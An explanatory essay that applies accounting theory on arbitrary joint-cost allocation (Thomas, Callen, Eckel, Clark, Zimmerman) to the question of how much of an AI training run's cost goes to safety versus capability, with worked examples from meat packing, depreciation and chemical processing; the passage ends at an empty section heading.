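# The arbitrariness thesis about joint costs, applied to AI training runs that serve both safety and capability

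## Joint costs and the training run

Suppose an AI developer spends $100 million on a training run, the long computation that turns data into a working model. The run yields one model, which the developer wanted to be both safer and more capable than the last. An outsider, perhaps an investor or a regulator, then asks how much of the $100 million went to safety. Developers have begun to publish similar figures. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Compute is the processing used to train or run AI models, which developers measure in operations or chip-hours.

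Accountants met the same difficulty much earlier in slaughterhouses, refineries and chemical works, where one process makes several products, such as meat and hides. They call the shared cost of such a process a joint cost. Manufacturers routinely divide joint costs among products using a few standard formulas. In 1969 and 1974, the accounting theorist Arthur L. Thomas argued that nobody can justify choosing any one of these formulas over the others. If Thomas was right, the question about the $100 million may have no answer of the kind the investor wants.

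### Joint, common and separable costs

A cost object is anything whose cost someone wants to know, such as a product, a project or a purpose like safety. When one cost serves several cost objects, an accountant who wants a figure for each needs an allocation, which divides the cost among them by a formula.

A meat packer pays $2,000 for a steer and its slaughter, then spends $300 on cutting and wrapping the meat and $50 on curing the hide. The $2,000 is a joint cost, meaning the cost of a process that unavoidably yields two or more outputs together. David Derichs, in a managerial accounting course at Aalto University, defines the split-off point as the stage at which joint products become separately identifiable. For the steer, this is when the hide comes off the carcass. The $300 and the $50 are separable costs because the packer incurs each for only one output. A packer who stopped curing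 hides would save the $50 but none of the $2,000.

The packer still has to value the hides in its warehouse when it closes the year's accounts, so it must assign them part of the $2,000. According to McGraw Hill's *Key Terms Introduced or Emphasized in Chapter 20*, a glossary for accounting students, firms must allocate joint costs in a "more or less arbitrary" manner.

A common cost, unlike a joint cost, pays for a facility that several activities share, although each could go on alone. The packer's refrigerated truck, which carries beef on one trip and pork on the next, is a common cost of the two meats. *Allocation of indirect costs*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, explains that with enough effort an accountant can trace common costs to the activities that caused them, for instance with timesheets, though the links are sometimes obscure. No amount of effort will trace joint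 costs this way. In Oxera's example, a well brings up oil and gas together, and the accountant has to split the cost using the two products' prices, their margins or their buyers' sensitivity to price.

Usage of the term "joint cost" varies. *Allocation Of Costs Among Products* (1943), a study by the Committee on Price Determination for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, treats joint costs as one kind of common cost. Under its test, which is still useful, costs are joint only when a change in the supply of one product moves the supply of the other in the same direction. The costs of a machine that processes raw material for several products fail this test, because once the machine is working at capacity, making more of one product means making less of another.

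An AI developer has costs of both kinds. A cluster of chips, like the machine, is a common cost of all the jobs that run on it. A log shows how many chip-hours each job took, and when the cluster is full, giving more hours to one job leaves fewer for the others. The developer can therefore use the log to assign $100 million to a particular training run with fair precision, but not to divide that sum between two purposes the run served at the same time.

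### Proportions and by-products

Economists also classify joint costs by whether the producer can change the ratio of the outputs. The Committee on Price Determination called proportions fixed when no change in the rate of output or in the plant can alter that ratio, and variable otherwise. Mutton and wool have variable proportions, since a farmer can breed sheep for one or the other. Economists disagreed about whether truly fixed proportions exist. T. J. Kreps thought they were frequent, especially in chemical works, where the process that makes nitric acid also leaves niter cake. Jacob Viner held that a producer can always shift the ratio at least a little. The committee took a middle position. It held that the ratio may be adjustable only within narrow limits and at great expense, and that this expense can be large enough to make a technically variable ratio fixed for every economic purpose.

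If a refiner can make slightly more gasoline while holding its other outputs constant, the added expense is the marginal cost of gasoline. When the proportions are fixed, the refiner can't change one output alone, and the committee concluded that economic theory then supplies no principle for dividing the joint cost. It also warned about an intermediate case, in which a firm can make only a few widely spaced combinations of products. The firm can compare the total costs of these combinations, but the difference between two totals may bear no relation to the marginal cost of any single product.

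A second way to sort outputs is by value. AccountingTools' *Joint products definition* explains that accountants call outputs joint products only when they have roughly equal economic importance. When the values are far apart, the more valuable output is the main product and the other is a by-product. An output with no market value is scrap. These labels depend on customers as much as on the process. Before the automobile, refiners distilled crude oil largely for kerosene and threw away part of the lighter fractions. When demand shifted to gasoline, they changed their methods to produce more of it. By the committee's figures, gasoline's share of the yield from average crude rose from under a third in 1919 to 44 percent in 1931. A former waste product had become the main product, and refiners had been able to vary its proportion considerably.

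### How a training run works

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer passes an enormous body of text through the model in small portions. For each portion, the model predicts the next piece of text, and a program measures the error (the "loss") and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a great many repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text.

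Later training continues to change those weights, mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the weights shift so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems and writing code alongside being helpful, honest and harmless as things this second stage teaches.

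The training run takes in data and compute, works on one set of weights throughout, and produces one model. This makes it an unusual case of joint production. A packer can divide a steer's carcass into products and weigh and sell them separately, but the finished model can't be divided into a safe part and a capable part, and a customer who uses it gets both qualities at once.

Pretraining and later training can each serve both capability and safety, so the cost of a run cannot be divided simply by charging the first to capability and the second to safety. Coding and harmlessness, both on Kaplan's list, come out of the same stage. Later training can also add more capability per operation than pretraining does. OpenAI's model o1 did substantially better than its GPT-4o on hard science and mathematics questions after a small amount of training in reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks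 the resources behind AI, estimates that the gain would have been negligible if OpenAI had put the same compute into more pretraining. Pretraining can serve safety too, as when a developer removes instructions for making weapons from the pretraining text.

### What is separable, and what counts as safety

Some safety spending is clearly separable. Suppose the developer also trains a classifier, a small second model that reads incoming requests and blocks those seeking help with, say, a biological weapon. The classifier has its own weights and its own entry in the compute log. If the developer canceled it, the main model would be the same. Its entire cost, say $2 million, is therefore a separable cost of safety. Some capability spending is just as clearly separable. Connecting a finished model to a search engine, for example, adds to what the product can do without changing the model's weights.

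The cost of safety is harder to separate within the run itself. A developer might train the model on a batch of examples in which the right response is to refuse a dangerous request, and log the chip-hours the batch took. The log accurately records the hours, but it has two weaknesses as a measure of what safety cost. First, the examples work only on a model that already understands requests, and the pretraining that supplied this understanding cost far more. Second, the examples may also change other behavior, for instance by making the model better at reading a user's intentions or by making it refuse harmless questions. In most of the run, which consists of general pretraining and reinforcement learning on a broad mixture of tasks, even the hours spent on safety cannot be counted separately.

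All of this assumes that people agree on what "capability" and "safety" mean. As a working definition, capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete when asked. Safety is how reliably the model, with the safeguards around it, avoids serious harm, whether from misuse, error, or the model's pursuit of goals nobody gave it. The definitions overlap, because a model that responds to what its user meant, rather than to what the user literally typed, is both more useful and less likely to cause an accident.

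Where to draw the line is disputed, and it depends partly on why someone is asking. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly and publicly disclose how they use their chips, so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in AI development. It therefore counts anything that improves capability as "capabilities" compute, even if the work also benefits safety, and puts classifiers that check for misuse in a separate category. It acknowledges that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. Under its definition, the whole $100 million is capabilities compute. An analyst with a different concern, such as whether safety teams have any say in how a model is trained, might reasonably give some credit for dual-purpose work.

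### The $100 million run and the research around it

Suppose the $100 million pays only for the compute used in the pretraining and later training of the one model. At $2 per hour for an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2024, it buys 50 million chip-hours, or about three and a half months on 20,000 chips. That is a modest run by the standards of the largest developers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends of these ranges gives a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion.

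The sum leaves out the $2 million classifier and salaries, which are a sizable expense. A somewhat speculative estimate from Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on staff and other expenses. Salaries are mostly a common cost, so timesheets could help divide them between safety and capability.

The largest omission is the compute a developer uses before the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the runs that produced their released models.

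| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from the filings for their January 2026 public offerings. OpenAI's total comes from press reports of figures shown to investors. For the final runs, Denain and Wu mostly started from estimates of the number of operations in each run and converted these to dollars using assumptions about how busy the chips were and their hourly cost.

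The estimated shares are highly uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. The shares also measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations, because chips sit idle less often during final runs than during experiments.

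Budgets have grown since then. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. The share that goes to final runs may have risen or fallen.

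Taken at face value, the shares imply that a company that spends $100 million on a run also spends between $340 million (at MiniMax's ratio) and $940 million (at OpenAI's) on other research compute. According to Denain and Wu, this money pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas before the company commits to a final run, and models that it never releases.

Much of the experimental work before the final training run can also serve both safety and capability. A developer might train four small models on different mixtures of data, test each for coding skill and for willingness to help with dangerous requests, and use both results to choose the mixture for the final run. The cost of the four models is then joint between safety and capability, just as the cost of the final run is. Other experiments are easier to assign to one purpose, such as one that only tests whether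 a safety classifier catches a new kind of misuse. What the developer learns from the four small models may also shape later models, so anyone who wanted the full cost of safety in this one would have to divide the cost of the experiments among models before dividing it between safety and capability.

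## Thomas's argument that joint-cost allocations cannot be justified

Anyone who charges part of a joint cost to one output has to pick a formula, and Thomas asked what could make one formula correct. He answered in two books for the American Accounting Association, *The Allocation Problem in Financial Accounting Theory* (1969) and *The Allocation Problem: Part Two* (1974). In the first he concluded that the allocations in published company accounts are arbitrary. In the second he added that they are incorrigible, meaning that no fact about the world could verify or refute them. In both books he recommended that financial accounting stop allocating.

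Thomas meant the argument to cover every allocation in those accounts, but he worked it out mainly for depreciation, the yearly charge by which a company spreads a machine's cost over the years it uses the machine. Depreciation presents the same difficulty as steers and training runs. A company that needs a machine for three years cannot buy the second year separately, just as a packer cannot buy a hide without the rest of the steer. Lamden, Gerboth and McRae (1975) quoted a description of depreciation as "a joint cost par excellence" in *Accounting for depreciable assets*, a monograph from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The machine's cost is joint among the years, among the products the company makes with it, and among the individual units it produces in any one year.

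### What a justified allocation would need

Thomas set minimum conditions for a theoretically justified allocation. The parts must add up to the total. The accountant must be able to specify the method unambiguously and in advance, which rules out choosing it after seeing the profits. The accountant must also be able to defend the method against every alternative.

Most formulas easily meet the conditions of adding up and being clear. A packer who always charges 25 percent of a steer's cost to the hide and 75 percent to the meat satisfies both. Defending a method is harder, because a good reason for it is not enough if a rival method has an equally good one.

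Callen (1977), in the McMaster University working paper *Financial Cost Allocations*, illustrated Thomas's argument with invented figures. In the example, project A costs $1,000, lasts three years and has no resale value at the end. It brings in $278 in the first year, $450 in the second and $500 in the third. Callen spread the $1,000 by a method called net revenue contribution. The table compares those charges with the charges under two other common methods, to the nearest dollar.

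| Method | Year 1 charge | Year 2 charge | Year 3 charge | Year 1 profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line (equal charges) | $333 | $333 | $333 | $55 loss |
| Sum-of-the-digits (3/6, then 2/6, then 1/6) | $500 | $333 | $167 | $222 loss |
| Net revenue contribution | $178 | $367 | $455 | $100 profit |

Every row adds up to $1,000, apart from rounding, and an accountant could name any of the methods in advance. There is also a reason to use each one. Equal charges suit a machine that is used equally every year. Falling charges suit one that needs more repairs as it ages, because lower depreciation then offsets higher repair bills. Net revenue contribution matches the charges to what the project earns. The same project makes $100 or loses $222 in its first year, depending on which reason the company finds most appealing.

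Thomas called this spread the allocation's range of ambiguity, which he defined as how much the amount charged to one recipient can vary with the choice of method. Across the three methods in the table, the first year's charge runs from $178 to $500, a range of $322. Including more methods could widen the range but not narrow it. When the range is large compared with the profit, a difference between two companies' profits may mostly reflect which methods their accountants chose.

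American accounting rules of the period required only that depreciation be "systematic and rational," which left companies a wide choice of methods. Defenders of this freedom held that managers usually choose the method that best fits their circumstances. If so, the method should vary with the kind of asset, but it hardly varied in a survey that Lamden and colleagues conducted in 1970 and 1971, with usable replies from 187 companies. These companies used the straight-line method for 80 percent of their groups of buildings, 77 percent of those of machinery and 74 percent of those of cars and trucks.

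Industries differed more. Airlines used the straight-line method throughout, while banks, insurers and other finance companies used it for about half of their asset groups. But Lamden and colleagues thought the differences had more to do with the size of a company's depreciation charges than with its industry. They also found that most changes of method raised reported earnings in the year of the change, and that 68 percent of the companies used one method for shareholders and another for the tax authorities on at least some assets. The survey undercuts the claim that managers were already finding the correct method, but it cannot prove that Thomas was right, since there might be a correct method that all the companies were neglecting.

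### Interacting inputs

Of the methods in the table, net revenue contribution has the best claim to a theoretical justification, and according to Callen, Thomas treated it as the only serious candidate. It starts from the project's constant yearly rate of return, which is 10 percent for A. The company has $1,000 invested during the first year, so $100 of the $278 counts as its return and the remaining $178 is the part of the original cost used up that year. The accountant repeats the calculation for the second year, with $822 still invested. The charges follow from the project's own revenue, so they appear to rest on a fact about the project rather than on the accountant's taste.

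Thomas objects that a charge based on a machine's contribution to revenue requires that contribution to be a definite amount. Companies earn revenue by using machines, buildings and workers together, and these inputs interact, so what they bring in jointly differs from the sum of what each would bring in alone. When inputs interact, no fact settles how much of the joint revenue came from each one, so the accountant has no ground for saying how much of a cost belongs to one machine or one year. He concludes that any division that adds up to the total is as good as any other, and that none meets the condition of being defensible against all its rivals.

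Callen uses a second project, B, to show the interaction in numbers. A might be a bakery's new oven and B a delivery van. Each would be of some use alone, but with both, the bakery can bake more bread and sell it farther away.

| | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | $1,000 | $500 | $1,484 |
| Cash brought in, year 1 | $278 | $94 | $450 |
| Cash brought in, year 2 | $450 | $250 | $750 |
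| Cash brought in, year 3 | $500 | $250 | $800 |
| Rate of return | 10% | 8% | 15% |
| Depreciation, year 1 | $178 | $54 | $227 |
| Depreciation, year 2 | $367 | $215 | $561 |
| Depreciation, year 3 | $455 | $231 | $696 |

Together the oven and the van cost $16 less than they would separately, and in the first year they bring in $78 more. The bakery would lose the whole $78 if it gave up either one, so there is equally good reason to credit the $78 to the oven or to the van. The first-year depreciation charges also no longer add up, since the separate charges for the oven and the van total $232, but the charge for the pair is $227.

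An accountant might try to get around this by charging each project for what it adds. Suppose the accountant counts B first and charges it the $54 it would have had alone. A then adds $173, which brings the total to $227. If the accountant counts A first, A's charge is $178 and B adds only $49. Both divisions add up exactly, so the choice between them depends on which project the accountant counts first, and nothing about an oven or a van settles that. (Callen's own proposal was to average the two orders, which he defended with three axioms.)

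Buying the oven a year before the van wouldn't help either. Callen pointed out that almost any new asset interacts with what a company already owns, and few projects would earn the same cash on their own. The bakery can't use the purchase date to work out how much of this year's revenue the oven is responsible for, because the oven now depends on the van's deliveries as much as the van depends on the oven's bread.

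Callen went further and wrote that one could just as reasonably charge half the depreciation to each project. Half of $227 is $113.50, which is more than twice what B would be charged on its own and well below the $173 that A adds even when the accountant counts it last. The claim that every division is as good as every other therefore seems too strong, at least for people who agree that no project should be charged more than it would be alone.

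Thomas's position can still hold despite this correction. The manager's complaint is about fair treatment and gives no evidence of how much of the van the first year used up. It also gives no reason to prefer any one figure for A between $173 and $178 over the others.

That gap is only $5 wide because the bakery could have run either project without the other. With true joint products, the gap is as wide as it can be. A packer who wants only the meat must still spend $2,000 on the steer and its slaughter, and gets the raw hide at no extra cost. A packer who wants only the hide must spend the same $2,000, and gets the meat at no extra cost. A rule that no product should be charged more than it would cost to produce alone therefore permits any charge to the hide from zero to $2,000.

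The $100 million training run is the same kind of case to the extent that the developer could not have made the model capable, or made it safe, for much less money. If dropping either purpose alone would have saved nothing, safety's share could be anything from zero to $100 million. If one purpose added an identifiable $10 million of training, the range would be $10 million narrower. The width of the range depends on how training works, so evidence can help determine it even when no evidence can justify choosing one figure within it.

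### Arbitrary and incorrigible

Thomas criticizes allocations as arbitrary, meaning that no conclusive reason favors one over its rivals, and as incorrigible, meaning that no fact could show one to be right or wrong. A number can have either defect without the other. If someone estimates a hide's weight by rolling dice, the figure is arbitrary but not incorrigible, because weighing the hide would show whether it is right. A depreciation figure on a tax return can be incorrigible but not arbitrary. If the tax code requires a particular schedule, the company has a conclusive reason to use it on the return, but no inspection of the machine could show that the amount reported had really been used up that year.

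Incorrigibility is easy to miss because accountants can check so much about an allocated figure. An auditor can find the invoice for $1,000, confirm that the company chose the straight-line method, and verify that a third of $1,000 is $333. These checks cover the input and the arithmetic, but not whether the year consumed $333 of the machine. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that a developer applied its formula correctly when it charged $40 million of a training run to safety, but the $40 million would still be incorrigible.

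Writers disagree about how the two defects are related. Callen argued that allocations are incorrigible because they are all equally justifiable. Leonard Eckel, in *Arbitrary and Incorrigible Allocations* (1976), treated incorrigibility as the underlying problem and arbitrariness as one sign of it. Eckel's view explains more. If there were a fact about how much of the oven the first year used up, an accountant could defend one method against all the others by showing that its figure matched the fact. Accountants can't justify one method over the others because there is no such fact.

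If financial accounting stopped allocating, as Thomas recommends, companies could no longer report the familiar yearly profit, which depends on charging each year with part of the cost of things that last for many years. The bakery could still report what it paid for the oven, how much cash came in, and what the oven would sell for today. The packer could list the hides in its warehouse at their selling price.

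Many accountants thought that was too much to give up. The American accounting theorist A. C. Littleton expressed the traditional view in *Allocation Problems*, an essay published long after his death (Littleton 2016). He wrote that companies buy productive assets for their power to help create products and revenue, and that accounting fails in its main function if it deals ineffectively with the data on such efforts and achievements. This is a strong reason to want a figure for each year's share of the cost, but it does not show how to find one. Thomas could agree with Littleton about the figure's importance and still deny that anyone had it.

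### Lowering the standard

Lamden and colleagues accepted Thomas's premises but rejected his demand for theoretical justification. They called it "extreme" and thought that probably no accounting method could satisfy it. Since American rules required companies to allocate historical cost, they saw the useful task as finding less demanding criteria for choosing among methods.

Thomas had already considered several sources of such criteria and found them inadequate for his purpose. An accountant might appeal to what other accountants believe, to the purpose of the figures, or to the merits of existing methods. Lamden and colleagues reexamined these sources with a lower standard in mind, with mixed results. The accounting concept of income proved useless as a guide. Accountants define income by the procedures they use to compute it, so they cannot use the definition to choose a procedure.

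The matching principle was more promising because it at least supplies an ideal, which is to charge each cost against the revenue it helped to produce. But the accounting profession's rule-setting body conceded, in a statement of principles that Lamden and colleagues quoted, that systematic allocation rests on assumptions about the pattern of benefits and the relationship between costs and benefits, "because neither of these two factors can be conclusively demonstrated." This is very close to Thomas's premise about interacting inputs.

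Readers' needs were another possible guide. Lamden and colleagues surveyed security analysts and lenders. The standard concept of depreciation, spreading historical cost over an asset's life, was the most popular ideal in both groups, but only 42 of the 137 analysts and 84 of the 187 lenders who replied chose it. The others split among several alternatives, such as adjusting for inflation or measuring the change in an asset's market value. The monograph concluded that readers had trouble saying what information they needed, so their answers could not supply criteria for choosing a method.

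The complaint that Thomas asked too much is reasonable as advice to a working accountant, because the packer can't leave the hides unvalued until someone finds a conclusive argument. But a lower standard only affects which methods a company may use. The resulting figure still doesn't measure how much of the cost one product or one year actually consumed, and Lamden and colleagues did not claim to have refuted Thomas on that point.

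### Redefining what the figures mean

Eckel challenged a different step, the move from "incorrigible" to "should cease." He argued that Thomas had tacitly assumed that traditional accounts are meant to state market values. After one year of net revenue contribution depreciation, the bakery's books carry the oven at $822. If that figure were meant to be the oven's market price, its failure to match any price would be a serious fault. But it is not a fault if the figure means only "cost not yet charged against revenue," because that amount need not equal what a buyer would pay.

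Eckel concluded that accountants must either stop allocating or redefine income so that only one method of calculation satisfies the objective behind the new definition. For example, if a year's income included any change in what the company's assets would sell for, depreciation would be the fall in the oven's resale price, and a dealer in used ovens could show that a figure was wrong. Defining income as revenue less straight-line depreciation would make the first-year loss of $55 correct by definition, but someone would still have to explain why anyone should want to know income in that sense. Eckel's requirement that the method satisfy an objective is meant to exclude definitions that only make a method correct by definition.

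Thomas replied that he and Eckel agreed on the main points. He called the theory of allocation in financial accounting "a wretched mess" and said it would not improve until accountants radically revised their notion of income. He added that it was also an ethical mess. Both men therefore opposed existing practice, but Eckel rejected the idea that giving up allocation is the only remedy.

Thomas's remedy can also be applied to AI developers. Dean and Larsen's definition counts the whole $100 million as "capabilities" compute instead of dividing it between safety and capability. This classification depends only on whether the run improved capability, which developers can find out by testing the model. But the resulting figure doesn't show how much was spent on each purpose, so an investor would be wrong to read "$100 million on capabilities" as "nothing on safety."

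Grinyer and Kouhy (1993), in *Matching and incorrigibility*, proposed a more cautious remedy for arbitrary cost allocation, which they regarded as a long-standing and potentially important problem. They sought to alleviate it by modifying and reinterpreting current matching practice. They deliberately kept to generally accepted accounting principles because, they argued, these are part of company law and can be expected to reflect practitioners' views.

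Changes of this kind are more likely to be adopted than a new concept of income, and they could reduce the ambiguity by removing the least defensible methods. If a regulator banned sum-of-the-digits depreciation, for example, the first-year charge for project A would run from $178 to $333 across the remaining methods, less than half the former range. However, no fact about the project would justify choosing one of those figures over the other. Grinyer and Kouhy accept Thomas's account of the problem but do not adopt his solution. Their reason for staying within accepted principles also appeals to what other accountants believe, which Thomas had refused to count as a justification.

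### Different costs for different purposes

Long before Thomas wrote, the American economist J. M. Clark argued in *Studies in the Economics of Overhead Costs* (1923) that different purposes call for different costs. An accountant who looks for one figure to serve every purpose must fail, he wrote, because no such figure exists.

The oven and the van show what he meant. If the bakery has neither and is thinking of buying only the van, the van's cost is $500. If it has already decided to buy the oven and is considering adding the van, the van's cost is $484, because buying both saves $16. Adding the van would bring in an extra $172 in the first year and $300 in each of the next two, a return of about 25 percent, compared with 8 percent for the van alone. Both cost figures are true and can be checked against price lists and sales, and neither requires deciding how much of the joint revenue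 the van "really" earned.

Clark can avoid Thomas's conclusion because Clark's costs do not have to add up to the total. The oven costs $984 as an addition to the van, and the van costs $484 as an addition to the oven. These figures sum to $1,468, which is $16 less than the $1,484 the bakery would pay for both. The costs of buying each alone sum to $1,500, which is $16 too much. A manager deciding on one purchase at a time does not need the figures to sum to $1,484. The requirement that the parts add up to the total comes from financial accounting, where every dollar the company has spent must eventually be charged to some year or product.

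So Clark's approach drops the requirement of additivity, and he would have agreed with what remains of Thomas's thesis, that no additive division is uniquely correct. The two differ mainly in emphasis. Clark stressed how many questions about cost have good answers, while Thomas stressed that "what share of the total belongs to this output?" does not have one. Later research moved toward Clark's emphasis. *Allocations of joint and common costs*, a review of the academic literature, observed that this work had had little effect on what companies did, possibly because its proposals often missed essential features of the settings in which people ask for allocations. The review called for methods that match the decisions managers have to make.

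In an article written after the 1969 book, Thomas himself conceded that an allocation unsuitable for general purposes may still be highly useful for a specific one. For instance, a customer who agrees to pay a manufacturer's costs plus 10 percent has to settle with the manufacturer how much of a machine's cost belongs to the contract. If they write equal yearly charges into the agreement, the formula prevents disputes, whether or not equal charges reflect how the machine wears out. Experience can show whether the formula prevents disputes, even though the charge itself remains incorrigible.

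Thomas thought that this had implications for managerial accounting, which serves decisions inside the firm, but that it left his conclusions about financial accounting intact. The distinction makes sense, because published accounts go to lenders, shareholders and others with different purposes, and an allocation that suits one purpose may mislead people who have another. In *Goals for Joint-Cost Allocation*, Thomas (1982) later reported an incompatibility among the goals that the literature had set for dividing joint costs. A developer that publishes one figure for "spending on safety" is closer to a company publishing accounts than to the parties to a contract. An investor may want to know how much money the developer could save by cutting safety work, while a regulator may want to know whether safety receives enough effort, and neither has agreed to a formula in advance.

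### Allocations as internal charges

If allocations are arbitrary, it is puzzling that profit-seeking companies still pay people to make them for internal use, where no accounting rule requires them. In *The Costs and Benefits of Cost Allocations* (1979), Jerold Zimmerman, an accounting professor at the University of Rochester, proposed that companies allocate costs because the charges affect how managers behave. He described two ways this could work.

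In one, the charge works like a tax. A manager with a generous budget may spend some of it on things that benefit the manager more than the company, such as a larger staff or a better office. When headquarters charges the division a share of central overhead, the manager has less left for such spending. In the other, the charge stands in for a cost that is real but hard to observe. A shared facility often seems free to the people using it, even though each additional user slows down everyone else.

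Suppose a company pays $1.2 million a year for a cluster of chips, and its teams use 600,000 chip-hours. An extra hour adds nothing to the company's bill, but it makes other teams wait. If the teams can use the chips for free, they will submit jobs that are barely worth running. If the company divides the bill by the hours and charges them $2 an hour, they will drop jobs worth less than $2 an hour to them. The company can watch the queue to see whether the charge works.

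The right charge for this purpose is the value of the work that an extra hour delays. That might be $5 when the cluster is full and nothing at night when half the chips are idle, and such charges would total $1.2 million over the year only by coincidence. Allocating the whole bill is therefore a rough substitute for the right charge. But the accountants already know the bill and the hours, whereas measuring delays would take time and money. A company could sensibly keep the $2 charge for that reason, as long as it doesn't deter too many useful jobs when chips are idle.

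Zimmerman's account is consistent with Thomas's premises. It does not imply that an hour on the cluster "really" costs $2, or that one way of dividing the bill matches the facts better than another. But on this account, an allocation does not need the kind of justification Thomas demanded, because a company can judge the charge by its effects, as it would judge a fine or a bonus.

How much this helps with a dual-purpose run, meaning a training run intended to make one model both safer and more capable, depends on whether anyone could respond to the charge by using less. A team can submit fewer jobs to a cluster, but a safety team billed for $40 million of the $100 million run could not use less of the pretraining, because the whole model needs it. The charge could still act as a tax on the rest of the team's budget. If the team cut anything, it would most likely be work it pays for separately,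 such as the $2 million classifier.

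## Three ways manufacturers split a joint cost

Manufacturers divided joint costs by formula long before Thomas argued that nobody could justify choosing one formula over another, and they still do. Martin's *Joint and By Products Bibliography* lists a 1906 article on dividing the cost of anthracite coal between the sizes for homes and the sizes for boilers. Accounting students now learn three main formulas: the physical units method, the relative sales value method and the net realizable value method. They may also learn a variant of the last one that gives every product the same profit margin.

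### Four answers for one process

Suppose a chemical plant spends $600,000 on a process that yields 40,000 litres of X and 20,000 litres of Y. At the split-off point, X sells for $10 a litre and Y for $40. The plant can refine all the X for another $200,000, which raises its price to $30 a litre, and all the Y for another $600,000, which raises its price to $80 a litre.

The physical units method needs only a count of the litres at the split-off point:

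Charge to a product = joint cost × (its quantity ÷ total quantity)

X makes up 40,000 of the 60,000 litres, so it bears two-thirds of the joint cost, or $400,000, and Y bears $200,000. That is $10 a litre for each.

The relative sales value method replaces litres with what the litres would sell for at the split-off point:

Charge to a product = joint cost × (its sales value at split-off ÷ total sales value at split-off)

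The X is worth $400,000 and the Y $800,000, so X bears a third of the joint cost, or $200,000, and Y bears $400,000. That is $5 a litre for X and $20 for Y. The accountant must multiply each price by the quantity produced in the period, including what the plant has not yet sold. Comparing only the prices, $10 and $40, would wrongly charge Y $480,000. According to ACCA's *Process costing* (2012), an article for trainee accountants, over 30 percent of candidates made this mistake on an exam question in June 2012.

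The net realizable value method starts from the final product and works back. The accountant takes each product's final sales value and subtracts its separable costs, then divides the joint cost in proportion to what is left:

Net realizable value = final sales value − separable costs

Charge to a product = joint cost × (its net realizable value ÷ total net realizable value)

Refined X sells for $1.2 million and costs $200,000 to refine, which leaves $1 million. Refined Y sells for $1.6 million and costs $600,000 to refine, which also leaves $1 million. Each product therefore bears $300,000 of the joint cost. If the plant sold one of the products unrefined, the accountant would use that product's value at the split-off point instead, as an open textbook from the University of Regina explains.

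The constant-gross-margin variant begins with the profit on the whole operation. Total sales are $2.8 million and total costs, joint and separable, are $1.4 million, so the overall margin is 50 percent. The accountant then gives each product whatever share of the joint cost will produce that margin:

Charge to a product = final sales value × (1 − overall margin) − separable costs

For X to earn 50 percent on sales of $1.2 million, its costs must total $600,000. Refining costs $200,000, so X bears $400,000 of the joint cost. Y's costs must total $800,000, including $600,000 for refining, so Y bears $200,000. These charges match those of the physical units method only by coincidence. If refined Y sold for $90 a litre, the variant would charge X $360,000 and Y $240,000, while the charges by volume would stay the same.

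The table shows the profit on each product if the plant refines and sells everything.

| Method | Joint cost charged to X | Joint cost charged to Y | Profit on X | Profit on Y | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical units | $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Relative sales value | $200,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 | $600,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Net realizable value | $300,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 | $1,400,000 |
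| Constant gross margin | $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 | $1,400,000 |

Y is more profitable than X under two of the methods, less profitable under one, and equally profitable under the other. Total profit is the same under all of them, because each method subtracts the same $600,000 from the same sales. As the Committee on Price Determination wrote in 1943, a firm needs only its total costs to work out its total income.

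### Whether to refine

The choice of method also doesn't affect whether the plant should refine its products. By the time X and Y separate, the plant has spent the $600,000 and cannot get it back, so it only needs to compare what refining adds to sales with what refining costs. Refining X adds $800,000 to sales and costs $200,000, a gain of $600,000. Refining Y also adds $800,000 but costs $600,000, a gain of $200,000. The plant should therefore refine both, which raises its total profit from $600,000 to $1.4 million.

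This calculation assumes that the plant could avoid all the separable costs by not refining. Derichs warns in *Advanced Cost Assignment* that some separable costs may be fixed. If $150,000 of the cost of refining Y were rent that the plant had to pay anyway, refining Y would gain the plant $350,000.

People are still tempted to use an allocated cost when they see one. ACCA describes an exam question from December 2011 about two joint products, A and B, each charged $25.20 a unit for the joint process. Refining A would add $8.00 to its price and cost $8.60, and refining B would add $10.00 and cost $12.20, so the firm should sell both unrefined. Only 23 percent of candidates chose that answer, while 37 percent, the largest group, chose to sell only B at the split-off point. ACCA suggests that these candidates noticed that B sold there for more than $25.20 and A for less. The result shows how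 easily an irrelevant figure can look relevant, but not how often experienced managers make the mistake, because the candidates were taking a foundation-level paper.

### The case for and against each method

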